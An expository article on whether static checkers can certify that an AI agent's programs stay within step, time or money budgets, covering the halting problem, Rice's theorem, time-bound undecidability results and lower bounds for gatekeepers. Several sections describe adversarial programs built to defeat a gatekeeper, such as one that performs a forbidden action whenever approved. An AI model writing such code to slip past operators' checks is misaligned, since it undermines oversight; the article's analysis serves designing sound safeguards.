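# Can a checker certify that an AI agent's program stays within a compute or time budget?

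## What a budget checker is asked to decide

AI agents are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for an operator. They do much of their work by writing and running short programs, and operators usually want to limit the resources those programs use. A *budget* is a limit on the steps, seconds, memory, tokens (the pieces of text by which language model providers bill) or money a program may use. There are two broad ways to hold a program to a budget. A *meter* counts use as the program runs and stops it at the limit. A *static checker* reads the program's code and accepts or rejects it before it runs. How far an operator can trust the checker's verdicts is largely a question for computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer.

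Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes an assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether each one may run. Suppose the gatekeeper's budget is one million steps, and the assistant submits this Python script, which Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, set as a warm-up exercise for computer science students:

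```
a = 0.0
while (a != 100.0):
    a += 0.1
print(a)
```

A *program* is a finite text in a programming language, and a *step* is one basic operation of the machine that runs it, such as an addition or a comparison. The script never stops, although it appears to need only about a thousand additions and a thousand comparisons, far below the limit. Computers round 0.1 slightly when they store it in binary, so after a thousand additions the total is about 99.9999999999986. The next addition takes it past 100, so the test for whether the total equals 100 never succeeds.

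Another of the exercises models the fault that froze every 30 GB Zune, a music player made by Microsoft, on 31 December 2008. A loop converts a count of days into a calendar year by repeatedly subtracting a year's worth of days. If it starts in 2008, a leap year, with a count of 365, it ends at once. With 367 it ends after one turn. With 366 it runs forever, because the loop continues while the count exceeds 365 but in a leap year subtracts only if the count exceeds 366. A gatekeeper who had tried the routine on any earlier day of that year would have found nothing wrong. Checking a program on all inputs is usually much harder than checking it on one known input.

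A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a program that can exceed its budget, and *complete* if it accepts every program that stays within its budget. A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no answer. It is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm eventually confirms every true case but may run forever on false ones. Whether a program stops on a given input is semi-decidable, since one can run it and wait for it to stop. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, because only its ringing is conclusive.

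### The halting problem

Waiting never confirms that a program will run forever, and no method of studying the code can settle the question for every program and input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the proof in its usual modern form. Suppose a procedure H always stops and correctly reports whether any given program halts on any given input. We can then use H to build a program q. Given the code of a program p, q calls H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own code. If H returns yes, q enters an endless loop; if H returns no, q stops at once. Now consider running q on its own code. If q halts, H returns yes, so q loops. If q does not halt, H returns no, so q stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

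Textbooks tend to credit this argument to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the argument nor the word "halt" there, although Turing did prove that an equivalent question, whether a program ever prints a given symbol, is undecidable. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) gives largely the same history.

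Ordinary-looking code can be just as hard to judge as the contrived program q. For example, a script might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle uses nearly the same script as an example and describes the conjecture as an open problem.

None of this settles the budget question yet, because the halting problem is about whether a program ever stops, however long it takes, whereas a budget sets a limit. It is easy to find out whether the Goldbach script stops within a million steps by running it for that many.

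### Rice's theorem and the clock

On this question, writers on AI governance most often cite a broader result, Rice's theorem, which is that every non-trivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. A property is *extensional* if it depends only on the *partial function* a program computes, which assigns an output to each input on which the program stops and nothing to the rest. Two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs therefore either both have the property or both lack it. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and some do not. The theorem holds for any Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express every computation, such as Python.

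The proof turns a checker for the property into a solver for the halting problem. Take the property of returning the square of the input. Given a program a and an input i, write a new program t that, on input n, first runs a on i, discards the result, and then returns n × n. If a halts on i, then t computes squares. If a does not, t never returns anything. A checker that recognised squaring programs would therefore reveal whether a halts on i, for every a and i. Squaring plays no special part here, and any other non-trivial extensional property would do. (If programs that never return anything have the property, one runs the argument on its opposite.)

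So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts all lists correctly or whether it stops on every input. Rice's theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, and it does not rule out settling individual cases. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, remarked that there is no "effective general method" but that "special methods for particular functions" will of course exist.

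Rice's theorem applies to one kind of budget, a limit on money. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, cites the theorem for the claim that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether an agent handling customer refunds at a financial firm stays within its refund limit. To make the theorem fit, McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, counts a program's effects on the world, such as payments and database writes, as part of its output. Two programs that return the same answers and issue the same refunds then either both comply or both fail to.

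The claim is correct, and an example shows this without the theorem. Suppose a program silently runs an arbitrary computation and, if it finishes, issues a refund above the limit. The program keeps to the limit exactly if the computation never halts. Pérez-Acle proved the general version, for any rule that permits some programs and forbids others based only on their visible acts and answers. However, the observer in his proof cannot see a program's internal steps and has no clock.

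Running time is not an extensional property, because it doesn't depend only on the function a program computes. Selection sort finds the smallest item in a list by going through all of it, puts that item first, and repeats the search on the remainder. On a list of n items it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which for 1,000 items is 499,500. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, and it never needs more than 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. Under a budget of 100,000 comparisons for a list of that length, merge sort complies and selection sort does not, although both compute the same function. Compliance with a budget is therefore not extensional, so Rice's theorem, which covers only extensional properties, does not settle whether a checker can decide it.

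Rice's theorem can't be extended to step counts by treating the number of steps as an output, as McCann does with refunds, because the enlarged theorem would be false. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, point out that one can decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, by running it and counting to seven. That property is non-trivial, and it would be extensional if step counts were outputs, so the enlarged theorem would wrongly imply that it is undecidable.

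A gatekeeper needs to know whether a given program stays within its budget, which is a different question from whether some fast program could compute the same function. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, note that Rice's theorem does not cover the running time of programs, but that classes of *functions* defined by running time are extensional. The second question is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem, but answering it would be of little use to the gatekeeper. For example, a program that sorts by trying every possible ordering computes the same function as merge sort, but may have to go through more than 10^32 orderings for a list of 30 items. The first question needs different theorems, such as those of Moyen and Simonsen (2019), who extended Rice's result to time and space in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's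 Theorem*.

### Three kinds of time limit

"Will it finish in time?" can mean at least three things, and they have different answers even for the two sorting programs.

A *fixed cap* is the same limit for every input, such as 100,000 comparisons. Selection sort exceeds that cap at 448 items, and merge sort somewhere above 8,000. Any program that has to read all of its input will exceed a fixed cap if the input is long enough, so in practice a cap comes with a limit on input size or applies to one particular input.

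An *explicit bound* T(n) is a formula in the input length n, such as 3n + 10 steps. If the bound is n² comparisons, both programs stay within it on every list.

An *asymptotic bound* fixes the limit only up to constant factors or as a growth class. "At most proportional to n log n" allows merge sort but not selection sort, while "polynomial time" allows both, because it requires only that the number of steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Asymptotic bounds are convenient in theory because they still hold when the program moves to a different machine. But they are a poor guide to what a run will cost, since even a program that takes 10^30 × n steps runs in polynomial time.

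For each kind of bound, it also matters how many inputs the bound must cover, and most of the difficulty comes from requiring it to hold for all inputs. If there is only one known input, its length is known too, so an explicit bound becomes a fixed cap. For example, a bound of 3n + 10 steps becomes a cap of 160 steps when the input has length 50. An asymptotic bound on a single input requires little more than that the program halts, since any run that halts is within some constant. A checker can always decide whether a program stays within a fixed cap on one known input by running it for up to that many steps and seeing whether it halts, though this may take as long as running the program itself.

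### What undecidability rules out

When a question of this sort is undecidable, what exactly is impossible? Only a checker that is sound, complete and certain to stop, for every program in the language. McCann states the limit in just this form. (The vocabulary needs some care here. In discussing content filters, McCann calls a filter complete if it catches every violation and sound if it raises no false alarms, which is the reverse of the usage above.)

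A checker that always stops can be sound by rejecting every program or complete by accepting every program, but neither checker is useful. The important question is how much soundness or completeness a useful checker has to give up.

Giving up completeness means rejecting some good programs. Type systems, which many languages use to reject ill-formed code before it runs, already do this. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a function that applies its argument to itself, which is harmless but is rejected by common type systems. They think such rejections hardly limit the usefulness of these systems. A budget checker might similarly reject every loop whose number of iterations it cannot bound. It would correctly reject the script that adds 0.1, but it would also reject some loops that finish promptly. This may be a minor problem for an agent, since it can rewrite the loop to run a stated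 number of times, such as a thousand, and resubmit it.

A checker that gives up soundness will accept some bad programs. It might, for instance, compute the effects of only a finite number of turns of a loop, a shortcut that *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) describes. Suppose a checker followed the first ten turns of the 0.1 script, recorded a rise of a tenth per turn and extrapolated to a thousand turns. It would accept a program that never stops. Bernardi and colleagues report that some researchers defend "soundiness", in which an analysis is sound apart from a few specific and well-defined exceptions. That may be good enough for finding bugs, but it is harder to defend when the checker's verdict is the only safeguard for an operator's money.

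A checker that isn't guaranteed to stop can still be what Norrish, in *Computability Results*, calls a semi-decision procedure. It can confirm that a program halts on one input by running it until it halts. For an explicit bound over all inputs, it can only confirm that a program should be rejected. It tries the inputs one after another, running the program on each for as long as the bound allows, and eventually exposes any program that breaks the bound. If the program keeps to the bound, the search goes on forever and the checker never approves it.

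One can also relax the conditions around the three demands by using a less expressive language or by requiring the program's author to supply a *certificate*, finite evidence that a terminating procedure can check. Undecidability also concerns the worst case. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones, although random programs are only a rough stand-in for scripts that an agent writes for a purpose.

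McCann's alternative is to check a program's requests instead of the program itself. In his design, a program can only request a payment, not make one. Each request is a finite piece of data naming the action, the target and the parameters, and a separate interpreter tests it against the policy before anything happens. Whether a given request would breach the refund limit is decidable, provided that every rule in the policy is a test that always terminates. The operator can't know in advance whether the agent will request an excessive refund, but the interpreter stops any such refund from going out.

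This protects the refund budget but not the step budget. The part of McCann's language that does the computing is still Turing-complete, and the policy applies only to requests, so a program can loop forever without making a request.

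## Which time-limit questions no program can decide

A checker can decide whether a program stops within 20 steps on every input, but no checker can decide, for every program, whether it stops within n + 1 steps on inputs of length n, or even within 2^n steps. For numerical limits, the question becomes undecidable once the limit gives a program enough time to read its whole input. Questions about asymptotic bounds, which leave the constants open, are harder still.

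### Fixed caps

A checker can decide whether a program stays within a fixed time limit on one known input by running it and counting its steps. Manuel Blum made this the second of two axioms he proposed in 1967 for any measure of the resources a computation uses. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) states the axioms for a function Φ, where Φ_a(x) is the amount of the resource that program a uses on input x. The first axiom is that Φ_a(x) has a value exactly when a halts on x. The second is that an algorithm can decide, for any a, x and m, whether Φ_a(x) = m. A checker can therefore test a cap of B by trying each m from 0 to B.

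The number of steps satisfies both axioms. Memory does too, because a program confined to m cells of memory has only finitely many possible configurations, so if it keeps running it eventually repeats one and then loops forever. Money does not satisfy the second axiom if a program can compute for free, because deciding whether a run costs exactly nothing requires knowing whether a program that has bought nothing so far will ever stop. The same is true of tokens. An operator can fix this by charging a little for every step, or by setting a step cap alongside the money limit.

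Whether a cap holds on every input is also decidable, even though there are infinitely many inputs. Such results are usually about *Turing machines*, simplified computers with a finite list of rules and one or more tapes divided into cells. At each step, the machine looks at the cell under each tape's head, may write a new symbol in it, and moves each head by at most one cell. In 20 steps, the machine can read at most the first 20 symbols of its input. Its first 20 steps on a longer input are therefore the same as on those 20 symbols alone, so if it stops within 20 steps on the short input, it stops at the same step on the long one.

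So it is enough to run the machine for 20 steps on every input of length 0 to 20. If the inputs are binary, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^20 = 2,097,151 of them. Running them all takes at most about 42 million steps, which a modern computer can do quickly. Each extra step in the cap roughly doubles the number of runs, so no computer could finish them for a cap of a million. Programs that can jump straight to any position in their input may need longer test inputs, but the number of inputs is still finite.

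This argument depends on what counts as a step. Python can multiply integers of any length with one instruction, and if each multiplication counts as one step, the conclusion changes. Take a polynomial p with integer coefficients, and a program that reads some integers, evaluates p on them and loops forever if the result is 0. The program stays within a fixed cap on every input exactly when the equation p = 0 has no solution in integers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every p. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives Rice's theorem from the same kind of equation, and notes that polynomials of degree four are enough, while the case of degree three is open. The problem remains undecidable for some fixed degree and number of unknowns, with only the coefficients varying, so a single, large enough cap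 already gives an undecidable question. A checker avoids this problem if it counts the steps in arithmetic according to the length of the numbers. Real processors do take more steps for longer numbers, since they handle a fixed number of bits at a time.

### Explicit bounds

Finite testing also works for a few bounds that grow with the input. For example, a bound of 10 + n/2 steps on inputs of length n allows 20 steps when n is 20, so a machine that keeps to the bound on those inputs never reads a 21st symbol. On longer inputs it also stops within 20 steps, which is below the bound. So the same 2,097,151 test inputs are enough to decide whether a machine keeps to the bound.

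Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, proved that nothing beyond this is possible for machines with several tapes, one of which holds the input and is read-only. The question is whether a given machine makes at most T(n) steps on every input of length n. It is undecidable if and only if T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n. If T(n) drops below n + 1 at even one length, a machine that complies can't read long inputs to the end, and finite testing suffices. (A formula can also drop below n + 1 for a silly reason. The bound n³ allows no steps at all on the empty input, every machine takes at least one, and so the correct answer is always no.)

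A machine with tapes takes n + 1 steps to read n symbols and find the blank cell after them. No checker can decide for every such machine whether it stays within a limit that always allows this many steps, even a modest limit such as 3n + 10. The exact threshold is specific to machines with tapes. A program that can jump around in its input can find the input's length in fewer steps, so even lower limits are uncheckable for such programs.

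The proof starts from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every machine H, whether H halts when it starts on an empty tape. (Such an algorithm would also solve the ordinary halting problem, where the machine is given an input, because a machine can be built to write any input on its tape before doing anything else.) Given H, Gajser builds a second machine, the trap, which uses its own input only as a clock. At each step, one head moves one cell along the input while the trap simulates one step of H on its other tapes. If H is still running when the head reaches the blank cell after the last symbol, the trap stops after n + 1 steps. If H halts before that, the trap enters an endless loop.

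The same idea takes a few lines of Python, with a somewhat larger bound because each turn of the loop involves several operations:

```
def trap(text):
    h = start(H)                # H runs on an empty tape
    for symbol in text:
        h.advance_one_step()
        if h.halted:
            while True:
                pass
```

Suppose H halts after 1,000 steps. The trap then stops on time on every input shorter than 1,000 symbols and runs forever on all the others. If H never halts, the trap stops on time on every input. So the trap always stays within its time limit exactly when H never halts, and a checker that could determine this for every trap would solve the halting problem. Raising the limit makes no difference, because a trap that exceeds it runs forever.

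The difficulty goes beyond the halting problem, because it remains even when programmers know that their programs always terminate. Gajser remarks that a slight modification would extend his negative results to machines that always halt. For any T(n) that a program can compute, it is enough to replace the endless loop with a delay of T(n) + 1 steps. The trap then halts on every input, but whether it keeps to the limit is still undecidable.

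For the same reason, readers should be careful with the remark in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* that its undecidability result "concerns programs with no bound on computation time or state space." A constant bound makes such questions decidable, but a bound that grows with the input generally does not. If an operator also limits the length of the input, for instance to 1,000 characters, the bound is again constant and the number of cases is finite.

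Whether a program stays within an explicit bound T(n) is undecidable, but if T(n) is computable, trying the inputs one after another eventually exposes any overrun. No procedure can eventually confirm compliance for every compliant program. If one could, we could apply it to the trap and eventually confirm, for every H that never halts, that H never halts. Simulating H at the same time would reveal when H does halt, so the two together would solve the halting problem. Compliance is therefore not even semi-decidable, so some compliant programs must go without a certificate.

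### The exception for one-tape machines

The answer is different for machines with a single tape, which holds both the input and the working memory. Gajser proved that a checker can decide whether such a machine stays within a given time bound, provided the bound is reasonably well-behaved and grows more slowly than n log n. This includes every bound of the form Cn + D. If the bound grows at least as fast as n log n and is never below n + 1, the question is undecidable again.

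The threshold exists because a clock is hard to build on one tape. A machine with several tapes can move along its input and simulate H at the same time. A machine with one tape has to carry information back and forth across the input, and each crossing takes about n steps. Gajser's one-tape trap fills the tape with marks and erases all but a fixed fraction of the remaining marks on each pass, so they last for about log n passes. It simulates at least one step of H every two passes. The procedure takes time proportional to n log n and simulates only about log n steps of H, but log n grows without limit, so if H halts, the simulation will reach that point on any long enough input.

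For time limits below n log n, neither this trap nor a cleverer one can work. The proof uses *crossing sequences*. The crossing sequence of a boundary between two tape cells lists the machine's state each time its head crosses that boundary, which is all the information the machine carries across. The lengths of all the crossing sequences add up to the number of steps, so a fast machine must have many short ones. There are a limited number of different short sequences, so some boundaries on a long input must have identical ones. Cutting out the tape between two such boundaries and joining the ends doesn't change how the machine behaves on the rest. An overrun on a long input can therefore be traced back to what the machine does on short ones, so a finite number of tests is enough.

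*Verifying whether One-Tape Turing Machines Run in Linear Time* (Gajser, 2015) shows that, to check whether a machine with q states stays within Cn + D steps on inputs of length n, it suffices to test inputs up to a length of the order of q^(2C). *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn + D* (Gajser, 2013) gives the example of a machine with 50 states and a limit of 100n + 1 steps. For that machine, q^(2C) is 50^200, a number with 340 digits. Much better methods are unlikely, because the problem is co-NP-complete for any fixed C of at least 2 and D of at least 1, and so has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. For the limit 100n + 1, Gajser also proved, without assuming anything about P and NP, that no checker runs in time proportional to q^24.

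Machines this fast can also do very little. Gajser showed that a one-tape machine whose running time grows more slowly than n log n runs in at most linear time. Hartmanis and Trakhtenbrot had independently shown in the 1960s that such a machine recognises only a *regular language*, a set of inputs that a device with fixed memory could pick out in a single pass. It can tell whether a text contains the word "refund", but not whether it is a palindrome or whether its brackets match. Ordinary programs have working memory separate from their input, which makes them much more like machines with several tapes, so the exception is of little use for checking them.

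### Asymptotic bounds

For any particular number C, a checker can decide whether a machine always stops within C steps, but no checker can decide for every machine whether such a C exists. Gajser's proof reverses the earlier construction, so that the new machine complies exactly if H halts. On an input of length n, the new machine simulates H for up to n steps. If H halts within those steps, the new machine halts at once; otherwise it runs a little longer before stopping. If H halts after 1,000 steps, the new machine's running time never exceeds some constant, however long the input. If H never halts, the running time grows with n. Gajser extended the result to every class of bounds that contains arbitrarily large constants, including linear, polynomial and exponential time.

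A checker cannot always decide whether a program meets a given polynomial time bound, even if the program is known to run in polynomial time. Sidles raised the problem in *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, posted on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer scientists. Given a machine promised to run in polynomial time and a number k, can one decide whether its running time is O(n^k), meaning at most proportional to n^k? Emanuele Viola posted a proof that one cannot, which inspired most of Gajser's undecidability results. Sidles adds that a 1978 monograph by Juris Hartmanis covers much of the same material.

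For k of at least 1, a similar argument starts from a machine H and builds a new one that simulates H for n steps. If H has halted by then, the new machine idles for n^(k+1) steps before it stops. Otherwise it stops at once. It runs in polynomial time either way, so it satisfies the promise, but its running time is O(n^k) only if H never halts. Swapping the two branches, so that the machine idles when H has not halted, makes its running time O(n^k) only if H does halt.

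Together the two versions prove something stronger than undecidability, namely that no procedure can confirm every case of compliance and none can confirm every violation. A procedure that confirmed every case of compliance could be applied to the original version to confirm every case in which a machine never halts, which is impossible. A procedure that confirmed every violation could do the same with the swapped version. When the bound is explicit, testing eventually finds every program that exceeds it, but no finite number of runs can refute an asymptotic bound, because a larger constant would fit them all.

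Even when a machine is known to run in polynomial time, no general method can compute a polynomial that bounds its running time. For any machine H, we can build another that, on an input of length n, simulates H for n steps and, if H halted at step h, idles for n^h steps. This new machine runs in polynomial time whatever H is, because h is a fixed number. Suppose an algorithm could return a valid bound for it, of degree d. If H halts, h is at most d, because otherwise n^h would eventually outgrow the bound. Running H for d steps would then show whether it ever halts, which no algorithm can decide for every H.

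### Rice's theorem for running time

So far, each question has needed its own trap. In 2008 Andrea Asperti proved a theorem that covers a large family of asymptotic questions at once, much as Rice's theorem covers extensional ones. Its central concept is the *complexity clique*, a set of programs in which each program is accompanied by every program that computes the same partial function with the same running time up to constant factors. The programs that sort lists in time proportional to n log n form a clique, which contains merge sort but not selection sort. The programs that run in polynomial time form another. Every extensional property also defines a clique, so Asperti's theorem includes Rice's as a special case.

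No non-trivial complexity clique is decidable, and the proof adds only one observation to the proof of Rice's theorem. Let A be a non-trivial clique. Programs that never halt on any input all compute the same function, the one with no outputs, and their running times are undefined everywhere. They therefore count as alike, so A contains either all of them or none. Suppose it contains none. (If it contains all of them, the argument applies to the complement of A, which is also a clique.) Pick any program a in A and, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, write a program t that first runs a given machine H on an empty tape and then runs a on the actual input.

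If H never halts, t never halts either, so t is not in A. If H halts, t computes the same function as a. Rice's proof requires only that, but this proof also requires t to be about as fast as a. It is, because H doesn't depend on the input and so adds the same number of steps every time, which doesn't affect the asymptotic running time. So t is in A exactly when H halts, and an algorithm that decided membership of A would solve the halting problem. The proof assumes that running one program after another takes about as long as their separate running times added together. Baldan and colleagues list a condition of this kind among Asperti's assumptions.

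It follows that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs in polynomial time. Asperti also proved that every *semi-decidable* clique is extensional. Running in polynomial time is not extensional, so it is not semi-decidable either. Gajser's trap gives the same result directly, because it takes n + 1 steps if H never halts and otherwise runs forever on long inputs.

Asperti's theorem applies to cliques, so it does not cover explicit time bounds. Suppose two programs compute the same function, one in 2n steps and the other in 5n. Any clique that contains one of them contains the other, but only the faster program stays within 3n + 10 steps on long inputs, so the programs that meet this bound do not form a clique. The theorem also cannot be extended to every property that depends on exact step counts, because one such property, "stops within 20 steps on every input", is decidable. Explicit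 bounds therefore need Gajser's separate proof.

Baldan and colleagues generalised Asperti's theorem in two ways. They replaced running time with what they call an abstract semantics, which consists of a description of each program's behaviour and a criterion for when two descriptions count as equivalent. They also dropped the requirement that the set be closed in the way a clique is. In their version, a set of programs is undecidable if it contains every program from one equivalence class and none from another.

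For running time, this shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs in time O(n log n), or whether it takes time at least proportional to n log n. The same holds for any other function in place of n log n. One of the theorem's conditions is a "fair" universal program, an interpreter that can run any other program without changing its asymptotic running time. One-tape machines have such interpreters, but machines with several tapes apparently do not. This theorem doesn't cover explicit bounds either. No explicit bound includes every program in a class such as linear time, because some of those programs have constants that are too large.

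The generalised theorem also limits sound checkers. Suppose a checker always stops and accepts only programs that run in at most quadratic time. It must then reject every program whose running time is proportional to 2^n. The set of programs it rejects contains that whole class, and the set is decidable because one can run the checker. By the theorem, the set must therefore contain at least one program from every other class, including some that run in constant time. Baldan and colleagues give the reverse example, in which a sound checker for programs that take *at least* cubic time must wrongly reject some that take exponential time. So a rejection alone never proves that a program is slow. The theorem leaves open how often a good checker would reject fast programs that people or agents actually write.

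### Degrees of undecidability

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks them by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them, starting from facts that an algorithm can check. One layer is enough to state that a program halts on a given input (*there is* a number of steps after which it has stopped) or that it meets an explicit time bound T(n), where n is the input's length (*for every* input, it has stopped after T(n) steps). Stating that a program runs in linear time takes two layers (*there is* a constant c such that, *for every* input, it stops within cn + c steps). Stating that it halts on all inputs also takes two, in the opposite order (*for every* input, *there is* a number of steps after which it has stopped).

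An oracle that correctly answers whether any program halts on a given input would settle every explicit bound (one given by a computable formula) with a single question, which is whether the search for an overrun ever halts. Linear time adds a layer because the constant c is not specified. One could ask the oracle about c = 1, then c = 2, and so on. If the program runs in linear time, some c eventually gets a yes. If it doesn't, the questions go on forever. So even with the oracle, this method only semi-decides the question, and no other method does better. Hajek (1979) proved in *Arithmetical hierarchy and complexity of computation* that linear time is *complete* for its level, meaning it is as hard as any question of the same two-layer form. *Polynomial Turing machines* (Spector, 2011) quotes Hajek's remark stating this result, which adds that the same is true of quadratic time.

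The table gives the result for each kind of limit. T(n) stands for a computable formula, and the machines have several tapes unless otherwise noted.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program stop within B steps on this input? | Decidable | Run it for B steps. |
| Does it stop within B steps on every input? | Decidable | It can read at most B symbols, so inputs of length up to B are enough. |
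| Does it stop within T(n) steps on every input, where T(n) is below n + 1 for some n? | Decidable | A program that complies cannot read long inputs to the end. |
| Does it stop within T(n) steps on every input, where T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n? | Undecidable; a checker can confirm overruns but not compliance | The trap complies exactly if H never halts. |
| Does a one-tape machine stop within Cn + D steps on every input? | Decidable | Crossing sequences repeat on long inputs, so short inputs are enough. |
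| Does a program that is sure to run in polynomial time run in time O(n^k)? | Undecidable; no checker can confirm every yes or every no | One can build machines that comply only if H halts, and others that comply only if it doesn't. |
| Does it run in polynomial time? | Undecidable; no checker can confirm every yes or every no | The programs that do form a non-trivial clique that is not extensional. |

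## What it costs to check a fixed limit

Running a program and counting its steps settles whether it stays within a fixed limit on a known input. But a trial run of a million steps takes as much computation as the real run it is supposed to vet, and the operator could have had the program's output by the time it ends. With a limit of 10^20 steps, a machine that performs a billion steps a second might need 3,000 years to finish the check. Decidability only guarantees an answer eventually. A static checker is useful if it can read the code and answer much sooner than the program would finish, and no checker can do that for every program.

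### A program that contradicts its checker

The proof adds a clock to the argument for the halting problem. Suppose a checker takes a program's code and a limit T, and always correctly reports whether the program stops within T steps. Now consider this program:

```
def contrary():
    T = 1000000
    if checker(own_code, T) == "stops in time":
        for i in range(T):
            pass
```

Here `own_code` is the full text of the program, including its copy of the checker. A program can always reconstruct its own text, by Kleene's recursion theorem. The program takes no input, so there is only one run to consider.

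Suppose the checker needs 1,000 steps to reach a verdict on `contrary`. When `contrary` runs, its own call to the checker also takes about 1,000 steps. If the verdict is that `contrary` stops in time, `contrary` then loops a million times and exceeds the limit. If the verdict is that it doesn't, `contrary` stops just after step 1,000. Either verdict is wrong, and would still be wrong if the checker took 900,000 steps.

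The checker can be right only if it takes about a million steps. The limit has then passed before `contrary` gets the checker's verdict, so "does not stop in time" is correct whatever happens next. A checker that runs the program and counts steps succeeds this way. It starts `contrary`, which starts its own copy of the checker, which starts `contrary` again, and so on. After a million steps, the outermost checker stops and correctly answers no.

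So a correct checker can exist, unlike a solver for the halting problem, but it can't be fast on this program. The program is very short. Only the number T changes with the limit, and writing T takes about log₂ T bits, which is 20 bits for a million and 40 for a trillion. Doubling the limit adds one bit to the code and doubles the checker's work.

An operator may accept a wrong verdict on `contrary`. If the checker quickly answers no, `contrary` stops at once, so the operator has only rejected a harmless program. Such a checker can still be sound, but it is incomplete. The T-step requirement applies to checkers that must be right about every program.

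### No shortcut past a trial run

Pérez-Acle proved this lower bound for a forbidden action instead of a time limit. His adversary runs the gatekeeper on the adversary's own code and budget. It then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and halts without performing it if the verdict is "forbidden". The same construction also works for time limits. He also treats a rule that a program must answer each of N requests within T steps, which is a time limit when N = 1. His adversary for this rule runs forever if the verdict is "permitted" and answers at once otherwise, much like `contrary`.

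Let t be the number of steps the gatekeeper takes on its adversary. The theorem states that

c × g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where ℓ is the length of the gatekeeper's input, which grows only like log T, and c₀ covers the few steps after the verdict. The factor c and the function g describe how much slower the gatekeeper runs inside another program than on its own. On a computer that can jump directly to any memory cell, g can be linear, and t must then be at least a fixed fraction of T. It follows that no gatekeeper that is always right runs in time polynomial in the length of the program and log T.

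Pérez-Acle compares such a pre-check with a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the program and blocks the forbidden action. The sandbox takes about T steps. In the worst case, an always-correct pre-check takes at least as many, up to a constant factor, so one that is faster on every program must sometimes err or give no answer. The constant depends on the pre-check, so in principle a pre-check could be several times faster than a run. In practice the possible speedup is small, because a program that contains the pre-check's code can run it about as fast as the operator can.

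For a simulation in the same paper, Pérez-Acle wrote eight gatekeepers and a generator that takes any gatekeeper's code and produces the adversary for it. He tested each gatekeeper against its own adversary at eight budgets, doubling from 8 steps to 1,024. One gatekeeper simulated the program for the whole budget, another for half of it, and a third for a number of steps equal to its square root. Of the other five, one searched the code for the forbidden instruction, one always permitted the program, one always forbade it, one flipped a coin, and one judged by the program's length.

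Full simulation took T + 1 steps and was right at all eight budgets, as well as on 40 harmless test cases. Each of the other seven gatekeepers was wrong at every budget. With a budget of 1,024, for example, the gatekeeper that simulated half the budget stopped after 512 steps, and its adversary performed the forbidden action at step 515. The adversaries' code was a few hundred characters long at every budget. The proof guarantees most of these results, so they mainly confirm that the construction works and that a program can carry it out automatically. The coin-flip gatekeeper is a special case because Pérez-Acle fixed the random seeds in his experiments, so the adversary could presumably reproduce the flip. A fresh coin flip would be right about half the time.

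### Finite memory

Every real computer has finite memory, so a program that runs long enough on it must repeat a configuration and loop forever. With m bits of memory, including the program's current position in its code, that happens within 2^m steps. Whether the program ever stops is therefore decidable by checking whether it stops within 2^m steps, but this limit is too large for the check to be useful in practice. For 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, it is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

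Any method faster than waiting would have to avoid the diagonal argument. Pérez-Acle sets T = 2^m and constructs a program whose code is about m bits long, up to a constant factor, and which forces an always-correct checker to take on the order of 2^m steps. However, this program contains a copy of the checker and may need far more than m bits of memory to run it, so the result doesn't show that checking programs limited to m bits of memory takes that long.

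He proved that a checker that is always right about those programs must itself use more than m bits of memory, minus an allowance that depends on the length of its own code. If it needed less, a program could run the checker within its own m bits and do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A gatekeeper with a small, fixed memory therefore cannot always be right about programs that have much more.

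No one knows whether a checker needs more than polynomial time to decide if a program with m bits of memory ever stops. The problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A proof that it takes more than polynomial time would settle a famous open question by showing that P and PSPACE are different classes.

### Random programs and hostile authors

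Pérez-Acle's simulations give some idea of how often a quick check fails on ordinary programs, which a worst-case bound does not measure. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The check ran each program for a short time and passed it if it had not yet performed the forbidden action. About 1.6% of the programs would eventually perform it.

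An 8-step test missed none of the offenders among the shortest programs but 30.2% of those among the longest. A 32-step test missed 0.2% of the offenders among the longest programs, a 64-step test missed two offenders in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. In a separate experiment on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, every offender acted by step 6. Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose eventual behaviour he could not establish, and some of these may be slow offenders.

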